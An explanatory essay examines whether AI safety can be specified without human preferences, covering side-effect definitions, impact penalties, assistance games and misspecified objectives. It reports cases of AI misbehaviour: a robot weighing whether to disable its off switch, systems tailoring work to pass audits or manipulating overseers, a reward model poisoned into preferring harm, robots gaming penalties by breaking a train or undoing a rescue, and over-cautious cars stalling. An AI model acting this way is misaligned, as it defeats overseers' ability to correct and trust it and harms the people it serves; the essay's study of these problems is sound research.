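# Can safe behavior in AI be specified without reference to human preferences?

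## What would it mean to specify safety without human preferences?

In AI safety, a specification is a statement, formal or verbal, of what a system must do and what it must not do. What it must do is usually easier to specify, because its builders know what the system is for. Researchers disagree about how to specify what it must not do. Those who work on assistance games (formal models in which a machine has to serve a person's goals without knowing them at the start), most prominently Stuart Russell, argue that a machine can avoid harm only if it knows something of what people care about. Others hold that engineers can state at least some safety properties without any model of people, such as that a system stays within its task, gains no power, or takes only actions it can undo.

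*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path, to show how a harmless-looking instruction goes wrong. A state describes the room at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An action is anything the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward. The reward function scores states or actions, and designers build the robot to get as high a score as it can. Suppose the reward function gives one point when the box reaches the far wall and subtracts 0.01 points per step. The straight line through the vase takes ten steps and scores 0.90, while the way round takes twelve and scores 0.88. Breaking the vase doesn't affect the score, so the robot goes through it to gain 0.02 points.

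The designer can penalize the robot for breaking a vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues note that it may not be feasible to find and penalize every such disruption. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into one part that scores the task and another that scores how the system behaves in its surroundings, whatever the task. Designers are more likely to get the second part wrong because it has to cover everything that can happen beyond the task. The dispute is over whether they can write that part without information about what people want.

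The broken vase is called a side effect, and definitions of that term differ in whether they depend on human preferences. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. An engineer can check whether breaking the vase was unnecessary by looking for another route across the room. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, so checking for them requires knowing what somebody desires. They point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has left on a wall and still have no information that anyone minds. Krakovna's definition doesn't require that information, but it also counts wheel marks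 on the carpet from the longer route as a side effect, since the straight path would have left none there. It is still the more useful definition because it separates whether a change happened from whether the change was bad.

### Where human values get in

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated room in which two robots protect the same vase by different means. Alice has been acting in the room for some time when a robot arrives. She asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase.

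One robot infers what Alice wants from the state of the room. She has been walking around and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. The reward for a state *s* is a weighted sum, *r(s) = θ · f(s)*, where *f(s)* lists features of the state (the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, which door they are at) and *θ* gives each feature a weight. The algorithm considers what Alice might have done before the robot arrived and looks for the weights that make the room's current state most probable. It gives broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walks around the vase. Human values enter this system as it runs, through its human model, the part that represents what people want, approve of, believe or do.

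The other robot has no such part. It loses points in proportion to how far the features of the room have moved from their starting values, and it also spares the vase. One could easily call its rule value-neutral, that is, open to checking from a description of the world and the action alone. Yet the rule protects the vase because the number of broken vases is on the list of features, and the researchers put it there. They put nothing on the list about dust or the temperature of the air. That is a built-in value judgment: a decision about what matters that designers make beforehand and fix in a number or rule, so that the running system need not make it. (The robot that models Alice uses a hand-made list of features too, so human values get into it twice.)

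A rule such as "Take no action that you cannot undo" might avoid both. It mentions neither vases nor Alice, and a program could check it mechanically in a toy room with a complete list of states. Human values would then explain only why anybody wants a robot that obeys the rule. It is harder to say whether the rule would remain independent of human values in a real house.

People who argue about value-free safety often have in mind different places where human values could enter a system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, says the agent itself must understand the value of everything around it relative to its objective if it is to avoid bad side effects. When someone's life is at risk, for example, knocking over a vase is acceptable, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. Krakovna makes a much weaker claim. She told the AXRP podcast that a measure of impact that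 is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, but that this may not matter much, because human preferences can go into how the measure represents the world or how it weights different options. Designers can fix both in advance, so a robot with such a measure need not contain a model of any person.

A robot's safety can depend on human values even if the robot needs no model of them, because its designers can make the relevant value judgments beforehand. No one disputes that people want safety because of things they value. The disagreement is over whether the designers' judgments can be few and simple enough to write down, and whether a machine that relies on them does well in situations the designers did not foresee.

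### Value-laden concepts

Some words contain a value judgment that a designer may not notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *value laden* defines a category as value-laden when it "passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably apply it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and desires. Researchers on impact measures (formulas that score how much an action changes the world, for use as a penalty) later used this definition.

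His example is a cure for cancer that must have no important side effects. If the cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters little. If it raises serotonin by 5% and the patient's emotional state changes markedly, most people would call that important. A machine could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell which one is important, because that depends on what people care about, which more knowledge of biology would not reveal. The word "poison" raises the same problem, since people disagree about whether vodka counts.

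Yudkowsky proposes using a wider and simpler category, impact of any kind. "Important impact" and "bad impact" are hard to define because they depend on everything people care about. "Impact" alone might be simpler, much as a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library that holds one particular book. A designer could then tell the machine to cure cancer with as few effects of any sort as possible, and to check the remaining ones with a human operator. The machine would need no list of what matters, though human values would still enter through the operator's answers. Researchers who adopted the definition also wanted a neutral measure as a safeguard in case a machine learned human values wrongly, because a safeguard built on the same learning would fail along with it.

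The definition leaves open whether a machine can learn such a category. A language model trained on human writing has learned a lot about which bodily changes people mind, and may apply "important" well enough in ordinary cases. Yudkowsky worries about unusual ones. Programmers might teach a system the category "person" from examples that don't include a cryonically frozen brain. By many natural measures, such a brain is more like a rock than like Alice, and only someone who knows why people care about persons would think to handle it carefully.

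### Why leave people out of the machine

Human models are informative, but Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that these models also bring dangers. Kumar and Garrabrant first distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures by which people judge, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with little time. A human model captures the judging procedure, whose results can differ from what people want on reflection.

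Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose a powerful system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers first inspect its designs for invented cities. If the system has learned about transit and nothing about the engineers, their approval of a design is decent evidence that it is good. If the system has also learned what people approve of, it may partly tailor its designs to pass the inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that the problem never quite disappears even when the system hasn't learned what people approve of, because engineers who repeatedly reject odd designs and rebuild the system will favor versions that get past them. They think this pressure is weaker than when the system has learned what people approve of. That seems plausible, but they argue from intuition and offer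 no measurement.

They also worry about programming errors. A faulty system that holds detailed information about human preferences can fail in ways that depend on that information. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed, and something close to it happened to a real language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that reversed both the reward and the penalty that kept the model's output close to natural language. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The model still wrote natural language but pursued negative sentiment, whereas reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text.

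Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judgment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that training them on 1,000 harmful pairs of answers from medicine or finance alone gave them a preference for harm that carried over to general questions. A control set of sound medical advice had no such effect, and none of the language models trained on the same harmful pairs was affected nearly as much. The researchers chose the harmful data deliberately, but the result suggests that the part of a system that encodes human preferences can be unusually easy to reverse.

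This argument also partly applies to built-in judgments. If a programmer reverses the sign on a hand-written penalty for broken vases, the robot will seek out vases to break. A human model widens the range of possible harm because it contains information about far more than vases.

*Thoughts on Human Models* also raises concerns about manipulation and threats. A system that models its overseers' psychology well can infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, and Kumar and Garrabrant regard a system that models people accurately as close in design to one that manipulates them. Outsiders can also put pressure on a machine that accurately holds and serves people's values by threatening what those people value.

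They admit, however, that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use. Proving theorems is a well-specified task that involves no people, but access to a superb theorem prover does not by itself produce a future anyone wants. A transit network is for passengers, so it is hard even to state the task of designing one without describing them. In 2019 they advised favoring training that was less likely to produce human models, for instance in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Today's leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human text, so the practical question has become whether a safety property *depends* on the human model that the system already contains.

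### Preferences are not the only human facts

A specification can leave out people's preferences and still refer to their welfare, rights, or norms. Suppose Alice is fond of a vase and wants it kept intact. That is a preference, meaning something she wants or would choose. If the vase breaks, the shards may cut her foot, which would harm her welfare (how well her life goes for her) whether or not she had any view about the vase. If it belongs to a neighbor, breaking it without permission violates his rights, even if he had meant to throw it out. Visitors in most homes also follow a norm against smashing things, and a robot could follow that norm without knowing why people do.

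Amodei and colleagues switch between these ideas without saying so. They remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect if everyone likes it, which makes preference the standard. They then describe the aim as not harming other agents' interests. Elsewhere, their office-cleaning robot has to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone because the phone might belong to someone, which makes ownership the standard.

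The differences matter because each standard requires different information. A rule against damaging other people's property requires a record of who owns what and who has given permission, but no ranking of outcomes. A rule against pulling on a human body requires a detector for bodies. Saisubramanian and colleagues recount how a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and caught it as she lay on the floor. A reliable detector would have prevented that without representing anything she wanted. A rule that makes no use of preferences can still depend on values, as both of these do. Property and permission are human arrangements, and somebody decided that hair, unlike dust, deserves protection.

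### Three tests for a proposed rule

It helps to ask three questions about every proposed safety property. Do human values enter in the running system, in judgments that designers fixed beforehand, or only in the reason for wanting the rule? What harmful acts does the rule permit? What harmless acts does it forbid? The last question matters because a rule can prevent harm by forbidding too much, as a robot that never moves will break no vases. Saisubramanian and colleagues report a milder case in Boston, where self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars could have edged forward to startle the birds, and the developers later added that knowledge.

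The two robots in Alice's house should be judged differently. The one that penalizes changed features gets its values from the designers' list of features, and it can still cause harm. When Shah and colleagues added a toy train that ran around a track, the robot immediately broke it to keep its position, one of the listed features, from changing. The robot also penalized useful actions. In another version, the train needed a new battery to keep running, but the robot's instructions covered only the purple door. The robot treated inserting the battery as a side effect, so it let the train run down.

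The robot that models Alice handled both trains correctly. In the battery case, it saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and inferred that she wanted the train to run. It also inferred, less sensibly, that she disliked having batteries around. It failed when the researchers moved the vase to a spot Alice had no reason to pass on the way to her goal. The robot could learn nothing about her wishes from an intact vase there, so it gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through the vase on its way to the door. The robot with the cruder rule went around it. The first robot's failure depended on its knowing where Alice had started. When it had to allow for every possible starting point, it also considered paths on which she would have broken the vase.

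## Why do assistance-game researchers say that avoiding harm requires knowing what people value?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepts that this works on a Go board. In the real world, he writes, "there is very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly". His argument has roughly four steps:

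1. Almost every action changes many things besides the one the designers had in mind.
2. A capable machine will push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme if that raises its score even slightly.
3. Only human preferences determine which of those changes matter.
4. A machine can therefore avoid harm only if it has information about human preferences.

Russell compares the danger of extremes to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gives a modern version in which a machine that has to prevent climate change eliminates the people who cause it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the more everyday example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks. Russell says they learn to make users' clicks more predictable, which may contribute to polarization.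 Because the objective doesn't include users' opinions, it doesn't stop the algorithms from shifting them.

The claim that only preferences determine what matters depends on Russell's broad use of the word "preferences". He means preferences among lotteries over complete futures, so Alice ranks whole courses of events, and gambles between them, rather than just objects such as vases. She would rank a future in which the shards of a vase cut her foot below one in which they don't, even if she has never thought about it. Preferences in this sense cover most of what people mean by welfare. But nobody can write down such a ranking, so Russell wants to build machines that are uncertain about it.

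### The assistance game

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed three principles for such machines, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates them. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine doesn't know at the start what those preferences are, and the third is that its information about them comes ultimately from human behavior. Russell counts commands, permissions and even artifacts as behavioral evidence.

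Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person H and a robot R act in a world with states *s*. At each step, H chooses an action *aᴴ* and R chooses an action *aᴿ*, and the next state *s′* follows with probability *T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)*. Both receive the same reward, *r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)*, where *θ* stands for what the person cares about. H knows *θ*, while R starts with only a prior, *P(θ)*. The prior gives a probability to each possible *θ*, and R updates these probabilities as H acts. Both try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor *γ* per step.

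Suppose Alice cares about at most two attributes, how long a delivery takes and whether a vase on the direct path survives. Taking the direct path saves two minutes but destroys the vase. The robot knows that each minute saved is worth 1 point to her, but it doesn't know whether she minds losing the vase. If she does, she loses 10 points. The robot can ask her, which takes half a minute.

| Robot's choice | Alice doesn't mind | Alice minds | Average if the chance she minds is 50% | Average if the chance is 5% |
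|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 2 | −8 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Go around | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then choose | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

At even odds, the robot asks. If a designer instead fixed the value of the vase at its average, 5 points, the robot would always go around and never ask, because it would have nothing to learn. Russell thinks his proposal differs from the standard model mainly in that the machine receives information about preferences while it is running.

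The game also gives the robot a reason to let Alice interrupt it. Suppose she is watching and can stop the robot in time to send it around the vase. If it heads for the vase and leaves the stop button working, it earns 2 points when she doesn't mind and 0 when she does. If the two are equally likely, it averages 1. If it disables the button, it averages −3. Russell reports a general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to prevent that person from switching it off. In this example, the result depends on Alice pressing the button when she minds and leaving it alone when she doesn't.

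The robot's behavior depends on its prior, however. If it starts with only a 5% chance that Alice minds, it does best by driving through the vase without asking, and one time in twenty it destroys something she values. Russell says that a robot in an assistance game has nonnegative value to people only "under certain assumptions" about its prior. One such assumption concerns which values of *θ* the prior allows. If the designers considered only minutes and vases, nothing Alice does can teach the robot that she cares about her cat. The designers make a value judgment when they choose which preferences to include, much as they do when they list the features that protected the vase in Alice's house.

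### What happens to the things an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mathematical version of the claim about extremes in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe each state of the world, *s*, by *L* attributes, and a person's utility, *U(s)*, rises with each attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so a state is possible only if *C(s) ≤ 0*, where *C* also rises with each attribute. The designers give the robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J < L*, and the robot increases this proxy as far as possible.

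Suppose a robot divides ten liters of water a day between a garden and Alice's drinking water. Her utility is *ln(garden) + ln(drinking)*, so each extra liter for either use matters less than the one before, and running out of either is disastrous. The robot's objective includes only the garden.

| Garden (liters) | Drinking water (liters) | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
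| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the robot helps, because the garden was dry. After five liters it does damage, and the damage grows without limit as her share approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which would increase the robot's score. They also prove that for any level of utility *u*, however low, optimizing any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually bring the person's utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This result holds exactly when, for every *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u*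 is compact. Loosely, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in Alice's water supply, tend to produce this condition.

Assistance-game researchers give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy they give the system to optimize includes only two of these. Whichever two they included, the result was a net loss in what they cared about.

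These theorems support Russell's claim about extremes only when their assumptions hold. They don't hold for a robot vacuum cleaner with ten minutes of battery, because it can't optimize without limit and clean carpets hardly compete with most of what Alice cares about. If Alice can always fill a glass at a tap that the robot doesn't control, her drinking water can't fall below a safe minimum and her loss is bounded.

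Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that helps the other side. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and its proxy matches the person's utility for the attributes it includes, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the person. With twelve liters a day, a robot that always leaves Alice her eight liters can double the garden's share from two to four without harming her. It doesn't need to know how she would trade water against roses, but it does need to know that her drinking water is among the things to leave alone. The omitted attributes in the model are by definition things a person cares about, so the robot needs a list of human concerns to know what to hold fixed. It can't avoid needing the list by holding everything fixed, because then it couldn't water the garden.

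Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the robot works. In the worst case this gains nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in the proxy, so the person does best to switch it off immediately. If the robot doesn't waste resources, the person can set the objective to the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resource. When the garden gets two liters and Alice eight, another liter adds about four times as much utility if it goes to the garden, so "water the garden" is a good instruction. At five liters each, the sensitivities are equal and she should stop the robot. This works only if she can react before the robot has changed too much. Her corrections also supply the information about preferences that Russell says the machine needs.

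### What people leave behind in a room

The robot that spared Alice's vase because she had left it intact learned about her preferences without asking her. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example of a clean carpet that people could have crossed but evidently avoided.

To make this inference precise, Shah and colleagues needed a model of how Alice chooses. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person makes a choice *c* with probability

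*P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])*.

Here *E[U(c)]* is the expected utility of choice *c*, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β = 0* the person chooses at random, and at very large *β* they nearly always choose the best option.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room three times, each time choosing between two equally convenient routes, one of which would knock over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it is still intact is one in eight. If breaking it would be 3 points worse for her and *β* is 1, she avoids it about 95% of the time on each crossing, so the chance that it is intact after all three is about 86%. A robot that initially thought she was as likely to care as not, and then found the vase intact, would now think the probability that she cares is about 87%.

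The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, extends this reasoning to every path that could have led to the present state. Shah and colleagues compared it with penalties for changing features and for losing access to states the robot could otherwise have reached. In one environment, the robot received no task but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. Neither of the robots with penalties picked any apples. The robot using the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, so it picked more. Across the five environments, the algorithm failed only when the vase stood where Alice would never have passed.

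The researchers also gave the algorithm wrong information about how long Alice had been acting. When it assumed too long a period, it still learned what to avoid, because a vase that had survived for 100 steps was even stronger evidence that she cared about it. But it no longer inferred that she wanted apples, since she would probably have collected more than two in that time if she did.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to enumerate every possible past by training networks to simulate a person's actions backward. The method reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. Copying a skill differs from recognizing what to leave alone, but the result suggests that the idea can work outside small grids.

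A more serious limitation is that the algorithm would not infer that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen. As Shah and colleagues point out, people didn't put the oxygen there, and it remains in spite of what they do. A household robot can do little to change the atmosphere, but a much more capable machine might harm people by changing conditions they have never had to maintain.

This work also helps explain why rules that don't mention preferences can succeed. Shah and colleagues argue that doing nothing is an appealing standard of comparison because people have already arranged the world to suit them. A penalty for changing Alice's room protects her vase partly because she had put the room in order. If burglars had just searched the room, the same penalty would discourage an AI from tidying it.

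### Can a robot act well if it knows nothing about preferences?

Russell says that a robot in an assistance game will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning it avoids changing things whose value to people it doesn't know. He adds that even a robot with no information about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give people more options. This seems to undercut his argument, since it suggests a robot can behave well without knowing what anyone wants.

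But uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot leave things as they are. Suppose a robot has no idea whether Alice wants a lamp on the left or the right of her desk. Moving it is as likely to please her as to annoy her, so the robot has no reason to prefer either side. It has a reason to leave the lamp alone only if it assumes she probably put it where she wanted it. Russell cites Shah and colleagues for his claim, and their algorithm makes this kind of assumption, so the robot's caution comes from a very general belief about human preferences. Their robot also isn't always cautious. It harvested apples nobody had asked for, and Shah and colleagues say it isn't clear that this is desirable.

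A robot needs less information about people's preferences if its rule is to give them more options. More options usually help a person, whatever she wants, and the robot could count them without knowing which she would choose, though it would still need a model of what she is able to do. But the rule also permits some harmful acts. Unlocking a medicine cabinet gives a three-year-old more options, and copying a neighbor's key for Alice gives her more options too. The rule also discourages some sensible acts, such as locking the cabinet again.

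Russell makes a partial concession. If leaving things alone and preserving options is good behavior for a robot that knows nothing about a particular person, designers could write those rules down instead of having the robot learn that person's preferences. Researchers have derived a penalty for lost options from a version of the assistance game in which the robot finds out the true reward only later. Such rules would still be justified by human preferences, but the robot would not need to know what Alice wants while it runs. It would also be less useful to her, since it might leave her lamp on the floor if the wind knocked it over.

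### Which failures are acceptable?

Another argument for human values is that training data may not show which rule people intended. Suppose engineers train a spacecraft to land on landing pads, and every pad in training is painted red and ringed with flags. On its first real flight, the craft finds a red crater and an unpainted pad with flags. The training data fit "land on red" and "land between flags" equally well, so a machine that favors simple rules may follow the first and land in the crater. People think the flags matter more because they have an idea, missing from the data, of what a landing pad should be.

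The same problem arises when engineers decide which failures they must never allow. The trainers of a self-driving car might accept that it sometimes crashes but not that it covers up a crash. A description of the two events doesn't determine which one is unacceptable. According to this argument, someone has to supply human values before a machine can avoid the failures people most want to prevent.

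That seems right, but the engineers may not have to supply many such values. One sentence about flags would solve the lander's problem, and a rule against hiding crashes would cover the car without a wider account of human preferences. This gets harder when engineers can't foresee which ambiguities will arise, which is close to Russell's claim that nobody can specify everything in advance. A machine also can't always avoid the question by doing nothing. The lander is falling and running out of fuel, so it has to land somewhere.

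### Behavior alone does not reveal preferences

Machines that need information about people's preferences can't get it from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The behavior is a policy, *π = p(R)*. An observer sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

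Any reward function can explain any behavior if the observer chooses the right planner. Suppose Alice always walks around the vase. She may want it intact and plan well, want it broken and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing at all and just walk that way. Further observation won't separate these explanations, because they all predict the same behavior. Under the Boltzmann formula, for example, if Alice gained 3 points from a broken vase and *β* were −1, she would still avoid it about 95% of the time.

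Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds very little code, so the explanation that Alice wants the vase broken is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation that she wants nothing is close to the simplest of all. They also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail, but the result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture.

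The solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. People judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Shah and colleagues make one when they treat Alice as roughly rational. Russell accepts that machines need an account of human error, since a machine that took people to be perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. But according to the theorem, the machine can't determine from behavior alone which account is correct.

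Language models may have learned many of these assumptions, because people often explain each other's motives in writing. But a machine that learns from such explanations has to assume they are mostly honest and accurate, and behavior can't confirm that either.

This removes an apparent advantage of learned preferences over written rules, though it doesn't refute Russell's claim that machines need information about preferences. Someone who writes a rule must decide beforehand which changes matter, just as someone who builds a machine to learn preferences must decide how behavior relates to what people want. Both decisions build in value judgments, and either can be wrong in ways that more data won't reveal.

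### Norms instead of preferences

Other critics accept that machines need human values but deny that preferences are the right way to represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of these values can't be compared on a single scale. Alice may have no answer if asked how many minutes of her time a vase from her grandmother is worth. In that case, the 10 points in the assistance game stand for a judgment she has never made. Her preferences may also change over time or differ between situations, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. If she wants to smash her neighbor's window, a machine whose only aim is to satisfy her preferences has a reason to help. Russell also acknowledges this problem, listing the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open questions.

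Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. They would still use learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related proposal, to build machines that fill gaps in their instructions the way workers fill the gaps that contracts always leave. Workers do this partly by giving weight to what their community regards as wrong. For example, a mover knows not to smash a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases.

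On this view, which changes matter depends on norms as well as preferences. This does little to help specify safety without human values, because norms are also facts about people. It does change what a machine has to know, since a robot that follows norms doesn't need to work out how much each person minds a change. But the robot may miss what is unusual about a particular person, such as Alice's attachment to a chipped cup that most people would throw away.

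### Safe action and useful action

Russell's conclusion can mean that *any* safe action requires information about human values, or only that actions that are both safe and useful do. His own work contains a counterexample to the stronger claim. In his 2024 talk, Russell describes formal oracles, systems that only choose the next correct step in a mathematical proof. He thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still have enormous economic value. Such a system needs no information about anyone's preferences while it runs. People supply the values when they decide which problems to give it and how to use the answers. In the same talk, he says that safety in general depends too much on context and culture to define, but he proposes clear prohibitions on a few obviously dangerous behaviors.

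The weaker claim is much harder to refute. A machine that acts in people's homes or cities has to change some things and leave others alone, and a description of the physical world doesn't determine which. The machine may get that information by learning about preferences, from norms, or from lists its designers wrote beforehand. Russell himself allows fixed objectives where people can completely and correctly specify everything relevant "within the machine's scope of action". A garden robot with its own water tank may well meet that condition. If the robot also controls the household's water supply, its designers have to consider the people who drink that water.

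## Can a measure of impact separate harmful change from harmless change?

Designers could use an impact measure, a formula that penalizes change of every kind, instead of listing the things a robot must leave alone. If the formula worked, the robot would avoid breaking Alice's vase even if neither it nor its designers knew that she owned one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the formula into a baseline, which is the state the robot compares with the present one, and a measure of deviation, which gives the distance between the two. At each step the robot receives

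*r − β · d(s; s′)*,

where *r* is the task reward, *d* is the deviation of the present state *s* from the baseline *s′*, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. A robot that crosses a room gains little by breaking a vase, so even a small *β* sends it around. A cooking robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs.

This works only if *β* lies in the right range, which depends on how much reward the designers give for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that performed best. They scored performance with a function that represented the designer's true preferences, which the robot never observed. This is a fair test of what a penalty can achieve at its best, but preferences helped to choose *β*.

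### Counting lost states

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible step brings this measure to its maximum, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. In one test, a box blocks the robot's way to a goal. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side, where the robot can still move it. The robot and the box cannot both return to their starting squares on either path, so both paths get the maximum penalty. The robot took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

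Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts all the states that an action makes harder to reach. Let *R(x; y)* be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In the simplest version, it is the probability that the robot can ever get from *x* to *y* if it tries. Another version discounts states that take many steps to reach. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

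*d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)*,

where the sum runs over every state *y* and *|S|* is the number of states.

Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left, a vase stands in the top middle square, and the goal is at the top right. The direct path takes two steps and breaks the vase, while the way around through the bottom row takes four. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 11, because it can break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only six. The penalty for breaking the vase, compared with standing still, is therefore (11 − 6)/11, or about 0.45.

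If the robot gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, it scores 0.98 on the direct path and 0.96 on the way around. With *β* = 0.1, the penalty lowers the score for the direct path to about 0.93 and leaves the other unchanged, so the robot goes around. The calculation uses only facts about which states lead to which, and nothing about Alice.

### What to compare the present with

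Only the robot moves in this room, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. To show where it does matter, Krakovna and colleagues built a grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot has to reach a goal square and can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. When the baseline is the starting state, the relative reachability penalty counts the eaten sushi as a loss, so the robot with this penalty took the sushi off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

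The designers can instead compare the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this inaction baseline caused a different failure when the robot's task was to rescue a vase that was about to fall off the belt. The robot took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot would have received a penalty for every further step that the vase stayed intact.

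The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized for an action only once, when it takes it, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. Designers also have to compare the later effects of acting and doing nothing, since a vase that the robot has just set on the belt is still whole.

Each of these baselines assumes something about the world. The starting state is a good standard only if the world begins in good order, and the burgled room did not. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that the inaction baseline assumes events will put the world in good order without the robot, which need not be true either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee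 in the car adds no penalty. They suggest using "follow the road" as the default, but they say it is hard to define such a default without reference to the task. Following the road is also what a competent driver *ought* to do, so this default contains a norm. The problem is worse for a nursing robot. If it stops bringing a patient water, it is doing nothing, so its penalty is zero by definition.

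### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and colleagues measured deviation by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions it never has to pursue. The robot pays for any action that changes how well it *could* pursue them. Let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be the most reward it could collect under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *∅* be the action of doing nothing. Then

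*Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

and the robot maximizes

*R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)*,

where *Scale(s)* is the sum of the *Qᵢ(s, ∅)* and *λ* plays the part of *β*. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the numbers in the auxiliary goals.

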